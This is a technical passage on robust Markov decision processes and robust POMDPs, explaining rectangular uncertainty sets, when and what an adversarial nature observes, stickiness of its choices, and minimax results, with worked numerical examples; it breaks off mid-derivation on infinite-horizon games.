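An uncertainty set is rectangular across states if nature's choice for one state doesn't restrict its choices for the others. It is rectangular across state-action pairs if nature's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choices for the other actions in the same state either. In symbols, the two conditions are

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_s\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a},$$

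where $\mathcal P_s$ contains the allowed probabilities for leaving state $s$, and $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ those for leaving it by action $a$. Iyengar worked with state-action pairs, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem developed the theory for the weaker condition in 2013. A separate margin of error for every state and action gives a set that is rectangular across pairs. If all the actions in a state share one budget of error, the set is usually rectangular only across states.

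Walley's bet on two linked coin tosses satisfies neither condition if we treat the first toss as the state, because nature can't make tails more likely after one result without making it less likely after the other. A rectangular set would remove that link and make the bet worthless to the agent.

When nature's choices for different states are linked, the best action in one state can depend on which other states the agent might have been in. A one-step example from Grand-Clément's notes shows this. In the first state, the agent's best action wins 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise wins nothing. In the second, the agent can choose a safe action that yields 0, or a risky one that wins 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 1. Nature chooses $p$, which is the same in both states.

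An agent that knows it will start in the second state should play safe, because nature would set $p=0$ against a gamble. Now suppose the two starting states are equally likely. If the agent plays safe in the second state, nature sets $p=1$ and the agent gets nothing in either. If it gambles half the time there, it expects

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is. The gamble does well in exactly the cases where the first state does badly. But an agent that finds itself in the second state and recalculates the worst case from there will want to play safe, which is the time inconsistency that Grünwald and Halpern described.

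With a rectangular set this conflict disappears, and the agent can solve the problem one state at a time. Let $v(s)$ be the most that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ onwards. If the set is closed, bounded, convex and rectangular across states, these values satisfy

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

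Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r$ is the immediate reward. We can find the values by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge. The resulting policy is stationary, meaning that the agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

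The order in which the agent and nature announce their choices doesn't matter here, but this doesn't follow directly from the minimax theorem. The theorem needs a payoff that is concave in the agent's strategy and convex in nature's, and the total reward $R(\pi,P)$ can fail this condition because the same choice affects many later steps. Grand-Clément therefore applies Maurice Sion's later version of the theorem to each state separately. When the values of the next states are held fixed, the payoff at a single state is linear in each side's probabilities. Rectangularity then allows nature to combine its best choices for the separate states into one model.

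This argument requires the set of allowed models to be convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed models is also allowed. A set that is rectangular across state-action pairs doesn't need to be convex, because nature can find the worst probabilities for each action separately. Its choice doesn't depend on which action the agent favours, so it loses nothing by choosing first. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because it can take the action with the best worst case.

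Convexity may still matter for computation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, classifies both kinds of rectangular problem as solvable in polynomial time when the set is convex and as NP-hard when it isn't.

Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that, in general, only rectangular sets allow this state-by-state method. For other sets, even computing the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof in the notes, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The agent earns 1 whenever the system is at the starting point. Nature may move the system only along the network's links, and the probabilities of moving into each point must add up to 1, as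 must the probabilities of moving out. Nature tries to keep the system away from the start for as long as possible, and it can't do better than a full tour. Computing the agent's worst case would therefore show whether a tour exists.

### When nature chooses again at every step

So far nature has chosen one model for the whole process. Suppose instead that it chooses again at every step, always from the same set $\mathcal P$, and knows all the earlier states and actions. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases according to what else nature has seen.

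| Nature chooses | What it has to fix |
|---|---|
| After seeing the current state and action | Probabilities for that action in that state |
| After seeing the current state, before the action | Probabilities for every action in that state |
| Before seeing the current state | Probabilities for every action in every state |

Let $V_{sa}$, $V_s$ and $V_\varnothing$ be what the agent can guarantee in these three cases, in the order of the table, and $V_{\text{once}}$ what it can guarantee when nature chooses a single model at the start. Nature can always disregard what it sees, and it can always repeat its first choice, so

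$$V_{sa}\;\le\;V_s\;\le\;V_\varnothing\;\le\;V_{\text{once}} .$$

A nature that sees the state and the action never has to fix more than one entry of the model at a time. Links between entries therefore don't restrict it, since it can choose each entry from a different model. Let $\mathcal P^{sa}$ be the enlarged set that contains every such combination, which is the smallest set containing $\mathcal P$ that is rectangular across state-action pairs. If nature sees only the state, it has to respect links between the actions in that state but not links between states. The corresponding set $\mathcal P^{s}$ is the smallest one containing $\mathcal P$ that is rectangular across states. For any closed and bounded $\mathcal P$, Grand-Clément's theorems give

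$$V_{sa}=\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P^{sa}}R(\pi,P),\qquad V_{s}=\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P^{s}}R(\pi,P).$$

On the right-hand sides, nature chooses once. Allowing nature to revise its choice benefits it exactly as much as enlarging the set does.

To see why, suppose the agent uses a stationary policy. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the probabilities it may choose and its reward is the agent's loss. Because nature fully observes this MDP, there is a stationary solution, so nature can make the same choice on every visit to a state. The agent gains nothing from memory, because nature's past choices don't restrict its future ones.

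Neither formula requires convexity, but it can matter if the agent can also use its memory on the right-hand side, where nature chooses once and the agent might discover what it chose. If nature sees the action, memory doesn't help the agent there, whether or not the set is convex. If nature sees only the state, Grand-Clément's result requires $\mathcal P^{s}$ to be convex.

The theorems also show when nature gains nothing from what it sees. If $\mathcal P$ is rectangular across states, nature can fix its choice for every state in advance, so seeing the current state doesn't help it. Similarly, the adversary in matching pennies lost nothing by committing to the rule "copy the signal" before the signal arrived. If $\mathcal P$ is rectangular across state-action pairs, nature can also prepare a response to every action, and all three timings give the same value. A planner who sets a separate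 margin of error for each action is therefore guarding, intentionally or not, against a nature that sees the action.

### Two actions and three answers

Grand-Clément uses one small process to compare these cases. From the starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. Nature chooses which action is which, so the set contains only two models. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and the system then returns to the start. The set is rectangular across states, because only the starting state is uncertain, but not across state-action pairs, because exactly one action must lead to the good state.

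Take a discount factor of $\tfrac12$. Rewards can arrive one step after the start, three steps after, five steps after, and so on, so an agent that always reached the good state would earn

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\cdots=\tfrac23 .$$

If nature sees the action before choosing, it makes that action lead to the bad state every time, and the agent gets 0. The enlarged set $\mathcal P^{sa}$ gives the same answer, because it contains a model in which both actions lead to the bad state.

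If nature doesn't see the action but may choose again on each visit, every visit is a round of matching pennies. The agent tosses a fair coin and reaches the good state half the time, for a payoff of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$.

If nature has to choose once, the agent can learn. It tosses a coin on the first visit, sees where the action leads, and then knows which action to take for the rest of the process. It gets half of the first reward and all of the later ones:

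$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac14+\tfrac16=\tfrac5{12}.$$

No policy can guarantee more than $\tfrac5{12}$. Averaged over the two models, the agent's first action is right half the time, whatever probabilities the agent uses to choose it, and at best the agent is right on every later visit. The average payoff over the two models is therefore at most $\tfrac5{12}$, and the lower of the two payoffs can't exceed their average.

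| Nature's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Anew on each visit, after seeing the action | $0$ |
| Anew on each visit, before the action | $\tfrac13$ |
| Once, with an agent that can't use its memory | $\tfrac13$ |
| Once, with an agent that can learn | $\tfrac5{12}$ |
| Once, and announced to the agent | $\tfrac23$ |

The agent gains $\tfrac1{12}$ by learning, but only because the set isn't convex. Suppose nature could choose any probability $p$ that the first action leads to the good state, with the second action leading there with probability $1-p$. It would choose $p=\tfrac12$, making both actions equally good on every visit. The agent would then have nothing to learn, and its payoff would be $\tfrac13$ even though nature chose only once. Nature would also no longer lose anything by announcing its choice.

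Choosing $p=\tfrac12$ is different from tossing a coin at the start to pick one of the two original models. After the coin toss, the same action works on every visit, and the agent can learn which one it is. With $p=\tfrac12$, the outcome is drawn independently on each visit. The agent gets $\tfrac5{12}$ against the coin toss but only $\tfrac13$ against $p=\tfrac12$.

### Static and dynamic uncertainty

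Iyengar distinguished a static model, in which nature chooses the probabilities once, from a dynamic one, in which it may choose again whenever a state and action recur. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) collects the relevant passages. He thought the static model correctly described estimation error, since the true probabilities are fixed and the planner doesn't know them. He worked with the dynamic model because he considered the static one NP-hard to solve. Nature has more options in the dynamic model, so any guarantee the agent has there also holds in the static one.

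Iyengar proved that if the set is rectangular across state-action pairs, a stationary policy has the same worst-case value in both models, so the guarantee is not overly cautious for such a policy. The values match because, as explained above, nature faces an MDP of its own and has a stationary best response.

Iyengar added that a stationary policy isn't optimal for the agent against a static nature. This is true in the two-action example, where the agent gains by learning, but the set there isn't rectangular across state-action pairs. For sets that are rectangular in this way, the saddle point in Grand-Clément's notes implies that learning can't improve the agent's guarantee. Let $P^*$ be nature's model at the saddle point. If nature fixes $P^*$ forever, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where memory doesn't help, so even an agent that learns can't earn more than the value. The 2024 survey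 therefore treats the best guarantee as the same under static and dynamic uncertainty in this case, although the equivalence fails when the agent only partly observes the state.

The equivalence concerns only the reward an agent can guarantee. An agent that estimates the probabilities as it goes may still earn much more than that if the true model is milder than the worst-case one.

Iyengar also warned that rectangularity isn't always appropriate and is especially troublesome when the process never ends. Without rectangularity, a dynamic nature can do much better than a static one, even against a stationary policy. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, a system has two states and the agent has only one action. The agent earns 1 whenever the system stays in the same state. At each step nature picks the probability $\lambda$ that the system will be in the first state next, and $\lambda$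 must be the same whichever state the system is in now.

A dynamic nature sends the system back and forth between the two states, and the agent earns nothing. A static nature has to keep to one $\lambda$. With a discount factor of $\tfrac12$ and a start in the first state, the agent then expects

$$\lambda+\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2=2\lambda^2-\lambda+1,$$

which is never below $\tfrac78$. Nature reaches that minimum at $\lambda=\tfrac14$. If the set were rectangular across states, a static nature could also hold the agent to 0, by choosing a model that always moves the system from each state to the other.

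### Turn-based and simultaneous games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, two players' actions determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave already noticed the connection with robust MDPs, and Grand-Clément's notes show how the timing of nature's choice determines the kind of stochastic game.

If the uncertainty set is rectangular across state-action pairs, the robust MDP becomes a turn-based game. The agent picks an action $a$ at a state $s$. This takes the game to an intermediate position $(s,a)$, where nature picks the probabilities of the next state. Each step of the original process now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt\gamma$. Both players see the current position when they move, and neither needs to randomise.

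If the set is convex and rectangular only across states, the agent picks an action at the same time as nature picks the probabilities for all the actions in that state. The agent may need to randomise, but nature does not, because only the average probabilities affect where the system goes next, and convexity guarantees that nature can choose that average directly.

One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a game with two doors. Nature unlocks one of them, and the agent tries one without knowing which is open. The game ends if the agent gets through, for a payoff of 1 at the left door or 2 at the right door. If the door is locked, they play again with all payoffs halved. Let $v$ be the value of the game. The agent's payoffs at each step are then

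| | Nature unlocks left | Nature unlocks right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries left | $1$ | $v/2$ |
| Agent tries right | $v/2$ | $2$ |

This is a table like the one for Morra, except that two of its entries depend on the value we are trying to find. If the agent tries the left door with probability $x$, it does best to make nature's two options equally good, and the result must equal $v$:

$$x+(1-x)\tfrac v2\;=\;x\,\tfrac v2+2(1-x)\;=\;v .$$

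The solution is $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$ and $v=2-2/\sqrt3\approx0.85$. The odds are irrational even though every number in the description is a whole number or a half. That can't happen in a game like Morra, where linear programming always finds rational optimal odds.

In a stochastic game, each player sees the other's past actions, whereas the agent in a robust MDP sees which state the system moved to but not which probabilities nature chose. This difference doesn't matter when rewards are discounted, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

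It can matter when the agent cares about its long-run average reward. Finite stochastic games still have a value under that objective, by a theorem of Mertens and Neyman, but players may need to remember each other's past choices to approach that value. According to *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025), earlier work found that in robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are rectangular only across states, an optimal policy for the average reward may not exist, or may have to depend on the whole history. If the uncertainty set is finite and rectangular across state-action pairs, the agent again has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy.

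### When nature doesn't see the current state

In the remaining case, nature chooses before it sees the current state. If the set is rectangular across states, the timing makes no difference. Otherwise nature must pick one model for all the states the system might be in, and a model that hurts the agent in one state may help the agent in another.

Nature now has partial observation while the agent sees everything. Suppose the agent uses a stationary policy. Before each choice, nature knows the previous state, the previous action and the probabilities it chose last time. From these it can work out a belief $b$, the probability of each possible current state. Its problem is then a POMDP, which it can solve by treating the belief as the state:

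$$w(b)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_s b(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,w\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $w(b)$ is the agent's expected payoff when nature holds belief $b$ and plays optimally. The minimum is outside the sum over states because nature must choose one model before it learns the true state. Nature learns the state and the action before its next choice, so its next belief is $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, the probabilities it has just chosen for that state and action.

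In the example where the system moves back and forth between two states, nature doesn't need to see the current state because it knows where it sent the system. Seeing the state matters only when nature is unsure of it, and then the agent may do best to change the probabilities of its actions over time.

Grand-Clément shows this with a process that starts in one of two states, near or far, with equal probability. From the near state, one of the agent's two actions reaches a goal worth 1, and the other leads to a dead end. From the far state, the agent's action makes no difference. At each step nature chooses between two models:

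| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near state, first action | Goal | Dead end |
| Near state, second action | Dead end | Goal |
| Far state, either action | Dead end | Near state |

The discount factor is again $\tfrac12$. In the far state, nature prefers model A, which ends the agent's chances. But the agent can exploit this preference by favouring the first action in the near state, where model A makes that action succeed.

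Let $z$ be the probability that the agent takes the first action if it starts in the near state. If nature opens with model A, the agent succeeds only when it starts near and takes the first action, so it expects $\tfrac z2$. If nature opens with model B, the agent succeeds at once with probability $\tfrac{1-z}2$. It also gets a second chance if it started far, because it is now in the near state. Nature knows this, since model B always leads from far to near, so they play a round of matching pennies in which the agent succeeds half the time. The second chance is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$, where the factors are the probability of starting far, the discount and the probability of success. The agent can therefore guarantee

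$$\max_z\,\min\Big\{\tfrac z2,\;\tfrac{1-z}2+\tfrac18\Big\}=\tfrac5{16},$$

which it achieves with $z=\tfrac58$ at the start and a fair toss afterwards.

A stationary policy must use the same probabilities in the near state at both times. If $z$ is above one half, nature can make the second action the one that succeeds on the second chance, so the agent succeeds there with probability only $1-z$. The best compromise is $z=\tfrac35$, which guarantees only $\tfrac3{10}$.

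The same process has a different value under each of the other arrangements. If nature sees the state and the action, the agent gets 0. If nature sees only the state, it chooses model A in the far state, and a fair toss in the near state gives the agent $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If nature has to choose one model for the whole process, an agent that moves from far to near knows that the model is B and is certain to succeed on its second chance. It can therefore take the first action with probability $\tfrac34$ at the start, which guarantees it $\tfrac38$. The agent's guarantee thus rises from 0 to $\tfrac{4}{16}$, $\tfrac{5}{16}$ and $\tfrac{6}{16}$ as nature first stops seeing the action, then stops seeing the current state, and finally can no longer choose again.

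In the near state, the agent sees the same thing at the start as it does a step later. Its best odds change because nature doesn't know whether the agent is near or far until a step later.

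## Robust POMDPs from 2015: agent first against nature first

In a robust POMDP, nature chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, as in the previous section, but the agent sees only observations instead of the state itself. Nature may also control how reliable those observations are, which gives it a power close to that of the adversaries in the next section.

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can condense its history into a belief $b$ about the current state. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

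$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Pr(z\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The belief update requires the transition probabilities $P$. In a robust POMDP, nature chooses $P$, usually without revealing it to the agent. The correct belief after a given history therefore depends on nature's choice, which depends on when nature chose and what it knew at the time.

### Methods from 2015 to 2021

The early papers focused on algorithms and left the order of play implicit. In *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), Takayuki Osogami proved that the agent's best guarantee is a convex function of its belief. Osogami used this to adapt value iteration, which solves robust MDPs by repeated substitution, and proved that the adapted method converges over an infinite horizon. According to *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020), Chamie and Mostafa in 2018 enlarged the set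 of possible beliefs to make it convex and looked for a policy that is robust over the whole set.

*Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) avoids the problem with the belief by giving the agent more information. Nature chooses a distribution over the transition and observation probabilities, with bounds on quantities such as its mean. At the end of each period, after the agent has acted, side information reveals which probabilities applied. In tests on controlling an epidemic, the resulting policies were more robust than those of an ordinary POMDP when the assumed distribution was wrong, and cost less than those of a robust POMDP.

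*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* limits the agent's memory instead. The agent has a fixed number of memory states, and the method pairs each of them with each state of the process, which produces a larger process in which the agent needs no memory. Finding the best policy is still hard because the policy must satisfy one constraint for each of the infinitely many models nature may choose. The method rewrites these as a finite number of constraints and then searches for a good solution, since finding an exact one remains infeasible. It can handle hundreds of thousands of states, and one of its test problems is planning the motion of a spacecraft.

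### Who sees what, and when a choice sticks

Bovy and colleagues put these methods into a single framework that states the timing explicitly. Each state produces an observation that only the agent sees, another that only nature sees, and a public one that both see. The agent remembers its own actions but never sees nature's choices, while nature remembers both its own choices and the agent's past actions.

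Nature chooses values for a list of variables, and these determine the transition probabilities for every state and action, including states the process isn't in. If two probabilities depend on the same variable, nature can't choose them separately.

A flag sets the order of play. Under "agent first", nature sees the agent's current action before choosing. Under "nature first", nature chooses without seeing that action and learns it afterwards. Bovy and colleagues note that nature first is equivalent to simultaneous play, because the agent can't see what nature chose.

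Stickiness determines how long a choice lasts. For each variable $v$, a rule

$$\text{stick}(v,\;\text{nature's observations},\;\text{agent's action})\in\{0,1\}$$

states whether the value that nature has just chosen stays fixed for the rest of play. If the answer is always 0 (zero stickiness), nature may choose afresh at every step, as in the dynamic model of the previous section. If it is always 1 (full stickiness), nature's opening choice is final, as in the static model. Under agent first, however, nature sees the agent's opening action before it makes that final choice.

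Their delivery drone illustrates the possibilities. A dented blade makes the drone drift with some unknown but constant probability, which calls for full stickiness. Wind changes over time, which calls for zero stickiness. An intermediate case is a city setting up monitors to catch drones in no-fly zones. The city tries different positions at first, and the drone's chance of being caught becomes fixed only when the city settles on one. Another intermediate rule, observation-based stickiness, fixes a variable as soon as it could have affected what just happened, judging by the agent's action and nature's latest observation.

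With the timing specified, the robust POMDP becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Under agent first, it proceeds as follows:

1. The position is a pair $(s,f)$, where $s$ is the state and $f$ lists the values that have become fixed.
2. The agent picks an action $a$, and the game moves to the position $(s,f,a)$, where nature observes $a$.
3. Nature picks values $u$ that agree with everything in $f$.
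4. Chance draws the next state using the probabilities that $u$ determines, and $f$ gains any values that stick.

Under nature first, nature picks $u$ before the agent acts, and the game stores $u$ where the agent can't see it. Bovy and colleagues prove that each policy in the robust POMDP has exactly one counterpart in the game, and that matching pairs of policies have the same expected payoff.

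The timing also affects the size of the game. With zero stickiness and agent first, $f$ is always empty, so the game has finitely many positions. With full stickiness, each of nature's infinitely many opening choices leads to a separate continuation.

### One number that governs two actions

In the simplest example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent acts once. Action $a$ wins 300 with probability $p$, and action $b$ wins 300 with probability $1-p$. Nature picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

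Under agent first, nature sets $p=0.1$ when it sees $a$ and $p=0.9$ when it sees $b$. Either way the agent wins with probability 0.1, so its expected payoff is 30. Under nature first, the agent can toss a fair coin between the actions and expect

$$\tfrac12\cdot300p+\tfrac12\cdot300(1-p)=150$$

whatever $p$ is. Nature can hold it to 150 by choosing $p=\tfrac12$. The agent's payoff is therefore five times as high when nature can't see its action.

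Now suppose nature has to show $p$ to the agent before the agent acts. The agent will choose whichever action is more likely to win, so nature still does best with $p=\tfrac12$, and the payoff is still 150. Revealing $p$ doesn't hurt nature because a single value of $p$ works against both actions.

That changes if nature may use only the two extreme values, 0.1 and 0.9. If $p$ is hidden, nature can pick between them at random with equal odds, which again limits the agent to 150. But if nature has to show the value it drew, the agent picks the action with a 90 per cent chance of winning and expects 270. As in matching pennies, nature can safely reveal its odds but not the result of the draw.

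The agent always knows which state it is in, so this example doesn't involve partial observation. The order matters because one number determines the chance of winning with each action, and lowering that chance for one action raises it for the other. If $a$ and $b$ had separate numbers, the set would be rectangular across state-action pairs, and seeing the action wouldn't help nature.

Both orders also give the same value when the agent can't see the state, as long as nature's choices for different actions are independent and its earlier choices don't restrict later ones. Nature can then choose a response to each action before seeing which one the agent takes.

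### Independent choices that stick

This reasoning can fail if nature must keep each value once chosen, because nature may benefit from knowing how the agent has begun before it fixes a value that matters later. Bovy and colleagues give an example with two variables, $p$ for action $a$ and $q$ for action $b$. Nature can set $p$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 and $q$ to at most 0.4, and its choice of one doesn't restrict the other.

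- **In the starting state,** $a$ wins 300 with probability $p$. Action $b$ wins 100 with probability $0.5-q$, leads to a second state with probability 0.5, and otherwise wins nothing.
- **In the second state,** $a$ wins 100 with probability $1-p$, and $b$ wins 100 with probability $q$.

The agent should always take $a$ in the second state, since $1-p$ is at least 0.6 and $q$ is at most 0.4. Nature should therefore set $q=0.4$, which makes $b$ as bad as possible in the starting state. The agent's opening actions are then worth

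$$a:\;\;300p\qquad\qquad b:\;\;100(0.1)+0.5\cdot100(1-p)=60-50p .$$

A low $p$ hurts an agent that opens with $a$, and a high $p$ hurts one that opens with $b$ and uses $a$ later.

With full stickiness and agent first, nature sees the opening action before it sets $p$. The agent gets 30 by opening with $a$ and 40 by opening with $b$, so it opens with $b$. Under nature first, nature must pick $p$ without knowing the opening action. The agent opens with $a$ with probability $\tfrac17$, which makes its expected payoff $\tfrac{360}{7}=51\tfrac37$ for every $p$. Nature can prevent the agent from getting more than that by setting $p=\tfrac6{35}$.

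If nature didn't have to keep the same $p$ throughout, it could use $p=0.1$ in the starting state and $p=0.4$ in the second. It would then not need to see the first action, and the agent would get 40 whichever player moved first.

| | Agent first | Nature first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero stickiness | $40$ | $40$ |
| Full stickiness | $40$ | $51\tfrac37$ |

Nature can do without a view of the action, or without the freedom to choose again, but losing both costs it $11\tfrac37$.

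### Why memory matters

When the agent sees the state and the uncertainty set is rectangular across state-action pairs, Iyengar's result implies that stickiness doesn't affect the agent's best guarantee. Bovy and colleagues show that stickiness can affect it under partial observation, even though the set is still rectangular.

In their example, both players first see a signal, green or blue with equal probability. After green, the process is in state X nine times in ten and in state Y otherwise. After blue, it is always in Y. A hidden draw then takes place, with odds that nature controls, and the agent bets on the result by choosing $a$ or $b$. Nature's number is $p$ in X and $q$ in Y, and $q$ can't be lower than 0.1. The expected payoffs are as follows:

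| | Bet $a$ | Bet $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| State X | $200p$ | $100(1-p)$ |
| State Y | $100(1-q)$ | $200q$ |

Nature's numbers take effect before the agent bets, so the order-of-play flag makes no difference here.

Suppose first that the agent could tell X from Y. It would bet $a$ with probability $\tfrac13$ in X and $\tfrac23$ in Y, and would expect $66\tfrac23$ whatever nature did. Nature could keep the agent from expecting more by setting $p=q=\tfrac13$, and wouldn't gain from being allowed to change these numbers later.

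But after a green signal, the agent can't tell which state it is in. Since X is much more likely, it bets on $a$ with probability $\tfrac13$, which is right for X but means betting on $b$ too often in Y. If nature isn't bound by its earlier choices, it can wait for the signal and take advantage of this. After green, nature lowers $q$ to 0.1, which makes $b$ nearly worthless in Y, and the agent expects only $64\tfrac13$. After blue, nature returns to $q=\tfrac13$, and the agent expects $66\tfrac23$. The average over the two signals is $65\tfrac12$.

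With full stickiness, nature must choose $q$ before the signal, and the agent can punish a low value by raising its probability of betting $a$ after a blue signal from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac7{10}$. The agent then gains exactly as much from a low $q$ after blue as it loses after green. Nature can do no better than $p=q=\tfrac13$, and the agent again gets $66\tfrac23$.

Iyengar's result relies on the agent having an optimal policy that needs no memory. Here, the agent bets differently in Y depending on the signal it remembers, and nature's best reply changes with the bet.

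Nature benefits only because it sees the signal too. If only the agent saw the signal, nature would have to choose one $q$ for both cases even with zero stickiness, and the agent would again expect $66\tfrac23$.

Bovy and colleagues add another stage to the example so that the same variable can matter twice in one play. The agent's value falls as nature's choices become fixed later, from about 74.03 with full stickiness to 71.90 with observation-based stickiness and 70.85 with zero stickiness.

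In this longer example, nature also has to randomise. It didn't need to in the other examples because the payoff was linear in nature's numbers, so a fixed average worked as well as a random draw. Here part of the payoff depends on a draw failing once and then succeeding, with the same $q$ setting the odds both times. This has probability $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $q=\tfrac12$ but only 0.09 at $q=0.1$ or $q=0.9$. Nature therefore does better by tossing a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 than by choosing the midpoint.

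### What the earlier methods assumed

Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier methods. Four use zero stickiness and agent first: Osogami's, Chamie and Mostafa's, Nakao and colleagues', and Saghafian's from 2018. The other two, *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* and another method from 2020 based on convex optimisation, use full stickiness and nature first. Nobody had used the remaining combinations. Bovy and colleagues explain that the two in use are the most intuitive ways to extend dynamic and static uncertainty to partial observation.

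They are also the two extremes. As in robust MDPs, nature can't lose by seeing more or by being free to choose again, so with the order of play written after the stickiness,

$$V_{\text{zero, agent}}\;\le\;\big\{V_{\text{zero, nature}},\,V_{\text{full, agent}}\big\}\;\le\;V_{\text{full, nature}} .$$

Planners can therefore get very different answers from the same model, depending on which family of methods they use. A guarantee computed with zero stickiness and agent first holds under any of the four arrangements, though it may be too cautious. A guarantee computed with full stickiness and nature first holds only if the true probabilities are fixed in advance and can't respond to the agent. That assumption is reasonable when the uncertainty comes from a dented blade, but not when it comes from an opponent who watches the drone.

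Saghafian's paper describes a single unknown model that is fixed from the start, which implies full stickiness with nature moving first, but its algorithm uses zero stickiness with the agent moving first. For a worst-case planner, this mismatch leads to too much caution rather than too little.

### Changing the order is not the same as exchanging max and min

Each version of the game has its own value, and Bovy and colleagues prove that for a finite number of steps this value doesn't depend on which side announces its policy first:

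$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{\theta}\,V(\pi,\theta)\;=\;\inf_{\theta}\,\sup_{\pi}\,V(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is nature's, and $\sup$ and $\inf$ stand in for max and min because a best choice may not exist. The equation holds for every stickiness rule and either order of play, and doesn't require a rectangular set. It might seem to contradict the finding that the order matters, but the two statements concern different things. In the one-step example, the values are as follows:

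| | Agent announces its policy first | Nature announces its policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Nature sees the action ("agent first") | $30$ | $30$ |
| Nature doesn't see it ("nature first") | $150$ | $150$ |

Exchanging $\sup$ and $\inf$ moves from one column to the other. Changing the flag moves from one row to the other and changes which policies nature can use. Nature's policy can be "0.1 after $a$, 0.9 after $b$" if it sees the action, but otherwise it must use a single number for both actions, which it may choose at random.

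Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover these games directly, because nature has infinitely many options. But the agent has only finitely many pure plans, since it has finitely many actions and observations and a limited number of steps. A geometric argument shows that this is enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

Suppose the agent has $n$ pure plans. Each of nature's plans gives $n$ payoffs, one for each of the agent's plans, which form a point in $\mathbb{R}^n$. Nature can reach any weighted average of these points by randomising, so its options form a convex set $C$. Let $w$ be the minmax value, which is the infimum over $C$ of the largest coordinate. Every point in $C$ has at least one coordinate that is $w$ or more.

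Now consider the points whose coordinates are all below $w$. They also form a convex set, and it doesn't overlap with $C$. Two convex sets that don't overlap have a flat surface between them, so there are weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of coordinates is at least as high at every point of $C$ as at any point of the other set. None of the weights can be negative, because the coordinates in the other set can fall without limit, which would make the weighted sum there as large as we like. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as probabilities. The weighted sum in the other set comes arbitrarily close to $w$, so

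$$\lambda_1c_1+\dots+\lambda_nc_n\;\ge\;w\qquad\text{for every point } c \text{ in } C .$$

If the agent plays its plans with these probabilities, it guarantees itself $w$, so its maxmin value is at least $w$. Since the maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, the two values are equal.

In the one-step example, $n=2$. When nature can't see the action, its points are $(300p,\,300-300p)$, which form a line segment from $(30,270)$ to $(270,30)$. The larger coordinate is smallest at the midpoint, $(150,150)$, and the weights are one half each. When nature sees the action, it can choose the two coordinates separately, so $C$ is a square with opposite corners at $(30,30)$ and $(270,270)$, and nature picks $(30,30)$. The theorem applies to both sets, but the value is 150 for the segment and 30 for the square.

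Bovy and colleagues derive the result from a 1986 theorem by López and Vercher on games in which only one player has infinitely many options. They first prove a version of Kuhn's theorem for these games. In Sion and Wolfe's game, which has no value, both players have infinitely many options.

The theorem also gives the agent an optimal policy. Bovy and colleagues describe the result as showing that a Nash equilibrium exists, but an equilibrium also requires nature to have an optimal policy. If $p$ could take any value strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, the agent-first game would still have a value of 30, but nature could only approach that value, not reach it. A closed set of allowed probabilities removes the problem in this example.

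### Games without a last step

Bovy and colleagues left open whether the result extends to games that never end, where later rewards count for less. Equality of the two values follows from their finite theorem if we cut the game short. Let $R$ be the largest reward in absolute value and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Ignoring everything after the first $K$ steps changes the payoff from any pair of policies by at most $\gamma^KR/(1-\gamma)$. It therefore changes the maxmin value and the minmax value by no more than that. In the shortened game these are equal, provided that the state includes a step counter so that rewards can shrink over time. In the endless game they can thus differ by at most

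$$\frac{2\gamma^K R}{1-\gamma}$$

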